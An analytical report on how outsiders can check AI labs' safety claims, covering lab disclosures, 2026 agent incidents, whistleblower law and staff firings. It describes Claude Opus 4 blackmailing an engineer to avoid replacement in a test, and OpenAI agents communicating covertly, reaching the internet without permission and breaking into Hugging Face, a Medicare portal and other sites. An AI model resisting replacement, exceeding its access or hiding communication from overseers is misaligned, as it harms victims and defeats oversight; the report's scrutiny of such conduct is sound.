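In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton wrote that the public had no good way to tell whether a company was keeping its voluntary commitments, and that the company had no incentive to be open about it (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*). California's law has since improved the incentive, at least for what labs write in their frameworks, but it has done less to help outsiders find out whether labs follow those frameworks.

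A single system card can contain hundreds of factual claims, and labs now publish many system cards each year, so a dozen contradicted claims is a tiny share of the total. The rest can't be assumed to be confirmed, because nobody outside the labs has had the evidence to check a large part of them.

### Bad news that labs published themselves

Labs have also sometimes revealed damaging information that they could have kept to themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 that described a test set in a fictional company, where the model read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

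Anthropic received plenty of criticism for this disclosure, and some people said the results made them trust the company less. Goldman worried that the backlash would make other labs less open. The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic will publish some alarming results. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with results it could expect to keep secret, because customers were about to get access to the model and could have run similar tests. Palisade Research, an independent group, published unflattering findings about OpenAI's o3 that same week.

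Anthropic has also reported its own breaches of procedure. In October 2024, it wrote that it had finished one round of required tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders could not have discovered either breach. But both were minor, and a lab might well admit a three-day delay while staying silent about something worse.

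Disclosures like these should raise a reader's trust in the lab's other internal claims somewhat, and more than favourable results would. How much more depends on how many comparable mistakes the lab did not publish, which outsiders don't know. Labs still have an incentive to disclose less. OpenAI drew some criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, while Anthropic's much fuller card for Opus 4 led to headlines about blackmail.

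## When labs knew of the 2026 agent incidents and when the public learned

OpenAI's 2023 security breach took at least 15 months to become public, and it was the only internal incident before 2026 with a known delay. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) got into outside websites and computer systems while labs were training and testing them. Investigations of these incidents produced unusually exact dates.

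Four dates matter for each incident: when it began, when staff first saw signs of it, when the lab understood what had happened, and when the public learned. If most of the delay came before the lab understood the incident, the lab was slow to detect it. Otherwise the lab was slow to disclose it, which, unlike slow detection, involves keeping a secret.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of what the agents did and what its staff noticed.

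From May 12, agents were leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI system meant for another purpose. On May 26, some of them reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time. On June 27, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call responders advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal system. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests on July 7.

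The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. Another alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI traced the breach to its own models. It told the public on July 21.

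OpenAI was slow to detect what its models had done, realising it 12 days after the attack began and admitting it one day later. It conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Staff had seen signs for eight weeks, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

OpenAI's admission within a day is weaker evidence of openness than it looks. On July 20, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Hugging Face might well have soon worked out who was responsible, so OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent.

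The public first heard about the May activity in early August, when OpenAI staff described it at a security conference, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The internal team had noticed it about ten weeks earlier. OpenAI supplied most of the dates for May and June, since the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly with data from one week in July. But the early dates make OpenAI look worse, which is a reason to believe them.

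### The German wiki

In a separate episode, agents working on web-research tasks used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, to swap answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates their first posts to May 24. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and began deleting what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16.

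On June 21, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The edits stopped the next day, apart from a brief flurry in early July. This is good circumstantial evidence that somebody at OpenAI noticed and stepped in, but it doesn't show that executives knew.

Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August. They and two colleagues published their findings on September 4, and Reuters reported them the same day in an article that Geo News republished as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face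 breach. Four people said attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers.

OpenAI's spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. OpenAI disputed one academic's view that the agents' tampering with the wiki was attempted hacking. It said it could not respond properly to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication.

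The next day, OpenAI confirmed the incident. It said it had usually treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as a research question to cover in documents such as system cards. It had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, and so had disclosed it quickly. It added that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish one within weeks. But Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

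None of these statements contains a denial that officials had known for weeks. The argument that the wiki did not belong in the Hugging Face report is also fairly weak, because to give a more complete account, the report covered other activity that OpenAI described as unconnected to the breach.

Willison found a deliberate cover-up hard to understand, since the evidence was already on public websites. OpenAI may instead have misclassified the incident and been too busy to reconsider. But the posts had been public for three months without anyone tracing them to OpenAI, so an executive could reasonably have expected them to stay unnoticed.

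Either way, the evidence points mainly to slow disclosure. If OpenAI understood the incident on June 21, detection took four weeks and the public learned of it 11 weeks later. If officials learned of it only in August, the delay in disclosure was shorter, but the incident still became public only when outsiders revealed it.

The closest thing to a misrepresentation may be OpenAI's reply to a member of Congress. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing. OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar (2026) complained that a footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The footnote makes it hard to call the reply false, but a reader could not have guessed from it that agents had filled a public website with thousands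 of messages.

### Government websites and Anthropic's tests

On June 19 local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed the responsible agency on September 10, using an inbox for public tip-offs. Agency staff read the email a day later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident after nine days.

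Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian government made the breach public on September 24. This was 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The government was largely responsible for the remaining 14 days. Some of its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

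The evidence shows both slow detection and slow disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

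OpenAI sent the email six days after the wiki story broke, so bad publicity may have led the company to send it sooner. But OpenAI had said the weekend after the story that it was still notifying people its models had affected in less serious ways, so it may have planned to send the email anyway.

OpenAI's search was also incomplete. It had named four affected Australian agencies by September 29 (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). It later gave notice of a sixth government site, and at the parliamentary hearing where OpenAI apologised again, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's claim without the transcripts.

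On September 25, the day after Australia's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in "unexpected ways". *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites* (Ruskin, 2026) lists two SEC sites and one with Census Bureau data. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hack an Education Department site. Without firm starting dates, we cannot tell whether OpenAI was slow to find these cases, slow to disclose them, or neither.

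Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during testing, according to a summary of recent incidents by Sibenco. OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face breach nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's disclosure could have come within days of the incidents or many months after them.

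### The dates side by side

| Incident | Began | Staff saw signs | Company understood | Public learned | What was slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages inside OpenAI | May 12 | About May 26 | After July 6 | Early August | Detection, then disclosure |
| Hugging Face breach | July 8 | July 19, with related warnings from late May | July 20 | July 16 (the breach); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Detection |
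| German wiki | May 24 | Probably by June 21 | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters' sources | September 4 | Mainly disclosure |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | By August 12 | September 24 | Both |
| US government websites | Not established | Not established | By September 25 | September 25 | Unknown |
| Three organisations accessed by Anthropic's models | Not established | Not established | By July 30 | July 30 | Unknown |

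The wiki and Medicare incidents each took about 14 or 15 weeks to become public, while OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach took 13 days. All three delays were much shorter than the one for OpenAI's 2023 breach, but incidents from May 2026 have had only about seven months to become public.

The agents' internal messages, the wiki posts and the Medicare breach all began before Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, but the public learned of them only in the ten weeks after it. As with Arthur Andersen's former clients, one scandal brought scrutiny that turned up other problems. The AI incidents have no comparison group, so nobody can calculate a likelihood of detection from them. But they suggest that at least some of the others would have stayed hidden much longer without the Hugging Face breach.

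The wiki and Medicare incidents have the clearest link to the Hugging Face attack. Von Arx and Slade Byrd began looking for agents on the open internet because of the attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed it.

### Incidents that left traces outside the lab

Outsiders discovered two of the six incidents without the lab's help. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems, and the researchers found the wiki posts. The public learned of three others from the labs, and of the Medicare incident from a government that OpenAI had notified.

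The wiki was unusually easy to investigate because it kept a public history of every edit. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, noted that the researchers had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. About half of the agents' usernames also suggested a link to OpenAI. Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which many other companies use, so they would have been harder to attribute if the agents had chosen blander names.

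Once researchers knew what to look for, they quickly found similar activity on other websites. By September 9, they had identified at least 12, some with activity from outside the period in the original report, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The sites included a chemistry teacher's wiki and an FBI site for public crime statistics. The FBI finding came 16 days before OpenAI's own announcement about US government websites.

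Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that one volunteer group had counted at least 14 sites with apparent agent activity. Most of the sites had only a handful of such posts, and much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company, so a trace can show that an agent visited a site without showing which lab was running the agent.

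Victims may not recognize an incident even when it leaves traces on their own computers. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach only when OpenAI emailed it, 12 weeks after it happened. The wiki's moderator saw the agents' posts within nine days but seems to have mistaken them for ordinary spam.

The agents' messages to each other inside OpenAI were even harder for outsiders to discover, because they had no website or server to inspect. The public learned of the messages because the same agents later broke into another company, which forced OpenAI to investigate and explain. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI, the public might never have learned what the internal team observed in May.

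Nobody outside the labs knows how many purely internal incidents there have been. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI staff member who had told *Time* magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked the company for a full list. Casar had already asked how often in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its authorised limits. METR listed as an open question whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a broader pattern. The delays in the table mostly describe incidents that reached somebody else's computers, so they can't be used to estimate how long a purely internal incident stays secret.

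### How the delays compare with reporting deadlines

California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 1, 2027, New York will require them to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Nolan reported that in the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must notify the AI Office of serious incidents within 15 days, and of the most severe within two days.

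If each of these deadlines applied and ran from the day the lab understood what had happened, OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, which took one day, would have met them all. Its email about Medicare came at least 29 days after its security team documented the breach, about twice as long as California allows and almost ten times as long as New York will allow. If OpenAI understood the wiki incident on June 21, a 15-day deadline would have expired on July 6, two days before the Hugging Face attack began.

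Deadlines like these would do little to speed up detection. Even if OpenAI had told Australia within 72 hours of August 12, the agency would have heard on August 15, eight weeks after the breach. A lab that monitors its agents poorly could obey the law and still report months late. It might even have a reason to monitor them less closely, since the deadline is counted from when it finds something.

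The US laws also probably do not cover these incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far do not. California's law, for example, covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lab could argue that agents swapping answers on an old wiki fall well short of that.

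The EU's rules are a closer but imperfect fit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident doesn't clearly count as either.

A report to a regulator may not reach the public. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report before September 4, European officials may have known about the wiki while members of Congress were still asking about other incidents. California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. A lab could therefore meet every reporting deadline without the public ever learning of the incident.

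A formal investigation might establish more of the missing dates. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the exemption could cover most of these incidents, because the agents were being trained or tested at the time.

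## Whistleblower law, employment contracts and retaliation at AI labs

Some OpenAI staff saw signs of the 2026 agent incidents weeks before the public heard of them. US law protects an employee who reports such signs to a manager or regulator in some circumstances, but almost never protects one who tells an outside evaluator or journalist, so it does more to get information to officials than to the public.

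### An employee with doubts about a system card

Suppose an engineer at a California lab helped run five tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model did alarmingly well in one. The system card describes only the other four and concludes that the model would provide little help. Nobody has been hurt, and the lab has broken no law unless the card itself breaks one.

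Until recently, the engineer would have had little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and nearly every state except New York protects only people who report a violation of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about these limits in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", because many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

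California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, improved the engineer's position by making some misleading safety claims illegal. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects certain employees who report a breach of its transparency rules, which include a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer therefore needs only reasonable cause to believe that the card breaks the ban, not proof that the model is dangerous. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

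Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above that threshold of harm. That is true of reports of danger, but the law separately protects reports of misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, at the largest developers, about whether the lab follows its own safety framework. If the card had misled readers about the model's programming skills or its conversations about mental health, SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported it.

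Whether SB 53 protects the engineer depends as much on their job as on the evidence. The law covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes someone who tests models for weapons risk, and probably excludes a programmer who came across the fifth result in a shared folder. SB 53 does not mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The programmer would still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place for other employees who report a violation.

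The engineer can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. If the lab retaliates and the engineer sues, the engineer must first show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the lab's conduct would deter other employees from reporting.

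None of this covers a conversation with a journalist or with an evaluator such as METR. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

A report to the attorney general may never reach the public either, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of them, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A reader might learn that several employees had complained about misleading statements, but not which lab made them. A lawsuit would reveal more, but only the attorney general can sue to enforce the ban on such statements, and the law gives the employee no share of any fine.

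### Securities law, European law and Congress

US securities law would help an engineer who reports a lab's misleading safety claim only if the claim also misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report suspected investor fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

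The engineer at a private lab should therefore go to the SEC before anyone else and argue that the missing test mattered to people buying the lab's shares. This argument would be easier to make if the result could have delayed the lab's main product than if it would have changed one paragraph of a long document.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

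The AI Act does not require labs to publish system cards, though, so a misleading card isn't automatically a breach. The engineer would have a better case if the lab had also left out the fifth test when answering a request from the European Commission, because the Act allows fines for misleading answers. The directive also works through member states' national laws, so it would probably be far more useful to someone in a lab's Dublin office than to someone in San Francisco.

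Congress has considered a wider American law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and five other senators, would protect current and former employees and contractors in any job. It would cover reports of a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

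The bill would apply less clearly to the engineer's case than SB 53 does, because a misleading card is not in itself a danger. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the lab had failed to deal with a real danger, or that the card broke a federal law such as the ban on deceiving consumers. Like SB 53, the bill covers reports to officials and managers but not to the press.

Grassley's bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to a committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, still listed that as its last action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,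 Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it by December 4, all still proposals.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can use it | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the law's transparency rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
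| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud against investors | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| Dodd-Frank Act | In force | People who report to the SEC, including at private companies | Suspected breaches of securities law | SEC |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Current, former and prospective staff; contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
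| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, unaddressed dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Employees with a legal right to speak may still have signed contracts under which speaking could cost them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Vox reported on May 17, 2024 that people who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

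Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's tests in India, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports in its case studies, *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, that he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing. He first described his decision on the forum LessWrong. *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's departures, notes that a separate confidentiality agreement still bound him.

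Sam Altman responded to the Vox article the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back, including one that Altman had signed in April 2023. The arrangement was therefore at least 13 months old when it became public, though Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause.

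Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

AIWI cites a LessWrong post that put the number of people bound by these agreements at more than 500 and the number publicly confirmed as released at only five. Most people who are released have no reason to announce it, so the second figure is not very informative. If the first figure is roughly right, hundreds of people knew about the agreements, and the public found out only after one of them gave up a large sum of money.

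Under the agreements, a former employee who knew before May 2024 that one of OpenAI's safety claims was misleading had a large financial reason to say nothing, so the lack of complaints from former staff in those years is poor evidence that the claims were accurate. Several contradictions emerged in the weeks after OpenAI withdrew the threat, but some of the people who revealed them had only just left and might have spoken then anyway.

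Anthropic, like OpenAI, had non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this on LessWrong in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise such concerns and to disclose the clause itself.

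The Right to Warn letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, asked labs for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 goes part of the way by forbidding contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, but a lab may still use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from talking to a newspaper.

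### Reporting a concern inside the lab

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, of the seven developers in its July 2025 index, had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy lets outsiders check some basic points, such as who would handle a complaint about a system card.

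SB 53 now requires large developers in California to offer a reporting channel, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies. Developers must let covered employees report anonymously and must update the person every month on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights, but criticised the law's protections overall.

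The monthly update may be the most useful part for the engineer with the missing test result, because it would show whether the lab was looking into the complaint. A series of empty updates would be a good reason to go to the attorney general.

It is hard to say how much staff trust these channels. The best evidence would be an anonymous survey of a representative sample at each lab, asking whether staff know where to report and whether they would expect retaliation. AIWI's case studies are weaker evidence. In all six of its named cases, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, which suggests that insiders often give their employer a chance to respond. Only one of the six involved staff at today's frontier labs raising concerns about frontier AI in general. The others concerned particular products or research at Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Tesla.

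AIWI also collected 16 cases in which people spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. It concluded that in those cases, internal channels for the concern didn't exist, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. But AIWI chose its 22 published cases from more than 70, and concerns that labs resolved quietly would be unlikely to appear in such a collection. The cases show that some people distrusted internal channels or found them useless, but not how common this is.

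In February 2026, anonymous insiders said OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who had seen information that later appeared in the news. A lab has a legitimate interest in finding leaks, but an employee who knows such a tool exists may doubt that an anonymous complaint would stay anonymous.

Winning in court may not make up for what a whistleblower loses. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI published its account.

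### Why labs keep secrets

Labs have good reasons to stop employees from deciding alone what to share. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Details of a lab's security could help an attacker get in, and a careful account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one. California's lawmakers accepted this reasoning when they exempted employees' reports from the public records law, writing that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety.

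The risk of a disclosure also depends on who receives it. An evaluator may have weaker security than the lab, and a journalist may not realise that an apparently harmless technical detail is dangerous. These risks probably explain much of why Bullock did not want the law to protect disclosures to private groups.

But the engineer in the example could report the problem without revealing anything dangerous. The sentence "The lab ran five tests and published four" contains no model weights, passwords or laboratory methods. An official who needed more detail could get it confidentially. Protecting dangerous information is therefore a good reason to restrict what employees disclose and how, but a much weaker reason to stop them from disclosing that a claim is misleading.

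The need to protect company secrets does not justify OpenAI's old exit agreements, because ordinary confidentiality agreements already protected those secrets. Kokotajlo's still did after he refused to sign the exit agreement. The non-disparagement terms also stopped people who signed from criticising OpenAI on the basis of public information.

### The October 2026 firings

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's outside review of it. Wang was a programme manager.

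OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on October 9, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific allegations. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a lab would reasonably want to protect.

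The three researchers answered in a four-page letter on October 8. They denied telling The Information about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model would be hard to monitor, which the site had reported on September 1. They also denied any improper communication with METR, and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Each of them also gave a separate account:

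- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning possible to monitor. He said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
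- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, adds that she said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

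Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three, that it cited their handling of information, and that talking to METR was part of Korbak's role. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether their handling of information was the real reason for the firings. Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts could both be partly true if the company accepted that he should talk to METR but objected to something he had shared.

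The timing made OpenAI look bad. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On September 29, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for sharing it. This is true only if the three shared nothing beyond what OpenAI had agreed to share, which is the point in dispute.

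Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan pointed out that, on the facts known at the time, the three former employees probably weren't whistleblowers in the legal sense. US law doesn't protect disclosures to METR, even when they reveal something important, so their legal position would be much the same whichever account of the firings is true. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that a protected report, such as a warning to a manager about catastrophic risk, contributed to the firings. OpenAI would then have to give a court the detailed evidence it has not made public.

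### What the firings show about deterrence

The letter's three signatories said that the company's communications about the firings had made current employees "afraid to speak". They knew OpenAI's staff well, but they also had an interest in showing that the company had treated them badly. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of concerns staff raised after October 1, compared with other labs over the same months. Only the labs have those figures, and even they would not know how many people considered reporting something and decided against it.

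The firings could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Employees who know which rule a colleague broke can avoid breaking it. If they know only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs over "sensitive information", the cautious response is to share less with everyone outside the company. The effect might be strongest among employees who deal with evaluators, and evaluators rely on those employees to find out whether a lab's process claims are true.

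OpenAI would reply, fairly, that it can't let people mishandle secrets just because they work on safety. It may also have legal or privacy reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case. But an independent person with access to the evidence could still check whether the violations were serious without publishing the secrets.

An earlier dispute also went unresolved. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody outside can prove retaliation in such a case. Outsiders find it equally hard to rule out, so current staff have to decide whom to believe before deciding whether to speak.

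The case is better evidence about former staff. A week after losing their jobs, the three published a detailed criticism of OpenAI under their own names. Anyone who had signed one of the exit agreements of early 2024 would have risked their vested equity by publishing such criticism. Former staff therefore seem freer to criticise OpenAI than they were then, but current staff have a new reason to be careful. If OpenAI's current safety staff do not dispute its next system card, their silence will be weaker evidence of the card's accuracy than it would have been before October.

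## Departing staff, press leaks and court documents

Few of the people who have told the public what happens inside frontier labs used a complaints channel. Some quit and posted their reasons, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. In a few cases, a lawsuit made private messages public.

### How often staff leave and where they go

Using LinkedIn profiles, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of recruits at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI were still there two years after joining. If people left at a constant rate, about 11%, 12% and 18% left each year. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) estimated attrition of about 9% among engineers at a dozen large technology companies.

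A second dataset shows a similar pattern. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Since 2022, their number has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If growth was that fast in 2025, then for every 100 researchers and engineers at the start of the year, about seven left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI.

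Such fast growth also reduces the share of staff who remember old claims. A workforce growing 97% a year becomes almost eight times as large in three years, so people who were at OpenAI in mid-2023 can make up at most about an eighth of its research staff in mid-2026. Many of the people who could contradict those claims now work elsewhere.

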